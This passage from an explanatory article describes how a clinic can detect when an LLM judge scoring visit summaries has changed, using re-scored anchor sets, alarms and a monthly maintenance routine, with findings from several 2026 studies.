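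Too few anchors can cause a changed judge to be mistaken for a worse system. Li simulated a judge that suddenly scored 0.25 lower, with only 50 anchors and one re-scored after every 20 outputs. The main alarm usually went off long before the anchor alarm, and the verdict was wrongly "system" in 48 of 60 HelpSteer2 runs. With 200 anchors and one re-scored after every five outputs, no run gave this wrong verdict. A wider guard window also helps, but it delays the verdict when the system really is at fault.

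The main setup cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score everything. Each call to the strong judge cost about 0.16 cents at Li's prices. Even with long transcripts and a separate call for each criterion, using the strong judge to score the clinic's 1,000 monthly summaries would probably cost around $100, so the clinic can drop the cheap judge. The main alarm would then react faster, and the clinic would need to re-score anchors often enough to keep up with it.

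### What anchors can't detect

A rubric change makes anchor labels out of date, as it does the labels used for PPI. Suppose the clinic adds a mandatory criterion, and 30 of 100 anchors that used to pass now rightly fail. If nobody updates the anchor labels, the average rescaled gap drops by 0.15, and the wealth passes 40 after 27 anchors, again ignoring other variation. The verdict would be "judge", although the judge has correctly applied the new rubric.

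The opposite mistake triggers no alarm. If the doctors start to need something the rubric doesn't mention, the judge's verdicts will still match the old labels. Li acknowledges that anchors go stale like this and recommends relabelling them periodically.

New inputs may also differ from the anchors. If the clinic opens a children's department and the judge misreads summaries of those visits, the main scores will fall while the anchor scores stay the same. The verdict will be "system" even if the summaries are good. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared judges' scores for AI research proposals before and after an update. Moving from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 made scores harsher by 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors but only 0.11 on the wider pool. Moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 shifted scores by 0.45 on the anchors and 0.73 on the pool. An anchor set can therefore overstate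 or understate a change in the judge.

Li's anchor alarm also tracks only the average gap. Gemma 4 was harsher than Gemma 3 on the weakest third of the proposals and more lenient on the rest, so much of the change cancelled out in the average. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the clinic should count the anchors that switch in each direction. If eight switch from pass to fail and eight from fail to pass, the pass rate stays the same even though the judge has changed its verdict on 16 summaries. As before, a repeat run with the same judge provides the baseline.

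### A maintenance routine

The numbers below are starting points that nobody has tested on visit summaries.

1. **Pin the judge and keep a log.** *LLM Code Smells* (2026) advises developers to request a fixed model version, record it with every run and change it only through a formal procedure. The log should also hold the judge's raw answers and note any that the software couldn't read. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had software that replaced some unreadable verdicts with a default answer, and without a log they couldn't tell how often this had affected their results.

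2. **Re-score the anchors.** The clinic can start with 100 summaries that the clinician has graded under the current rubric, and have the judge score all of them before each monthly batch. In Sunkavalli's study, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes reliably, but the smallest change needed about 100. Twelve ordinary tests a year would bring back the false-alarm problem, so the clinic should use an e-process or lower the p-value threshold to about 0.004.

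3. **Collect fresh expert labels.** Each month the clinician grades about 30 new summaries, drawn at random. This takes around five hours and covers types of visit that the anchors don't. The margin of error will be wide in any one month, but after three months she will have 90 recent labels. She should also note anything she dislikes that the rubric doesn't mention, since neither alarm can detect a missing criterion.

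4. **Relabel after a requirement change.** The clinician regrades the anchors on the affected criteria before the new rubric version takes effect. The clinic then calculates a new baseline and restarts the bet at $1. Each restart brings a new 5% chance of a false alarm, so it is best to group small changes to the rubric together.

5. **Renew the anchors.** Twice a year, the clinic replaces about a quarter of them with recently graded summaries, including new types of visit, and restarts the bet.

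6. **Test a new judge before using it.** *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends handling model updates like any other software component that a team has to test and approve. The clinic should run the old and new judges on the same anchors while the old one is still available.

If the verdict is "none", the clinic carries on but keeps collecting expert labels, because Li's monitor missed 17 of the 60 simulated system failures on HelpSteer2.

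If the verdict is "judge", the clinic leaves the system alone for the moment and marks the latest scores as provisional. It checks the log for a new model version, an edited prompt or unreadable answers, and returns to the old judge if it can. Otherwise, the right repair depends on how the judge changed. Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls on anchors to find out:

- If all scores have shifted by a similar amount, the clinic can correct them with expert labels for the new judge. In Sunkavalli's data, recalibrating with 100 human-marked essays removed the false 133-point decline almost entirely on average.
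- If the judge now ranks outputs differently, no formula can convert the old scores, and the clinic has to re-score its stored summaries.
- If the judge no longer distinguishes good outputs from bad ones, the clinic shouldn't use it. After an update from Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2, 93% of the proposals got the same score, although the written explanations still differed from one proposal to the next.

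The clinic then scores September's and October's summaries with the same judge, because the system may have become worse even if the judge has changed.

If the verdict is "system", the clinician first reads about 30 of the failed summaries with their transcripts. If she would have passed most of them, the judge is probably misreading a new type of visit, and the clinic needs new anchors and perhaps a better prompt. If she agrees with the failures, the clinic checks whether visits have become more complicated, then looks for changes in its own software and settings and in the supplier's model. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in its coding tool, Claude Code, to make it respond faster. It reversed the change on 7 April after users said they preferred the higher setting. The change did not affect the service other companies use to access its models, so a customer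 who checked only the model version would have missed the cause.
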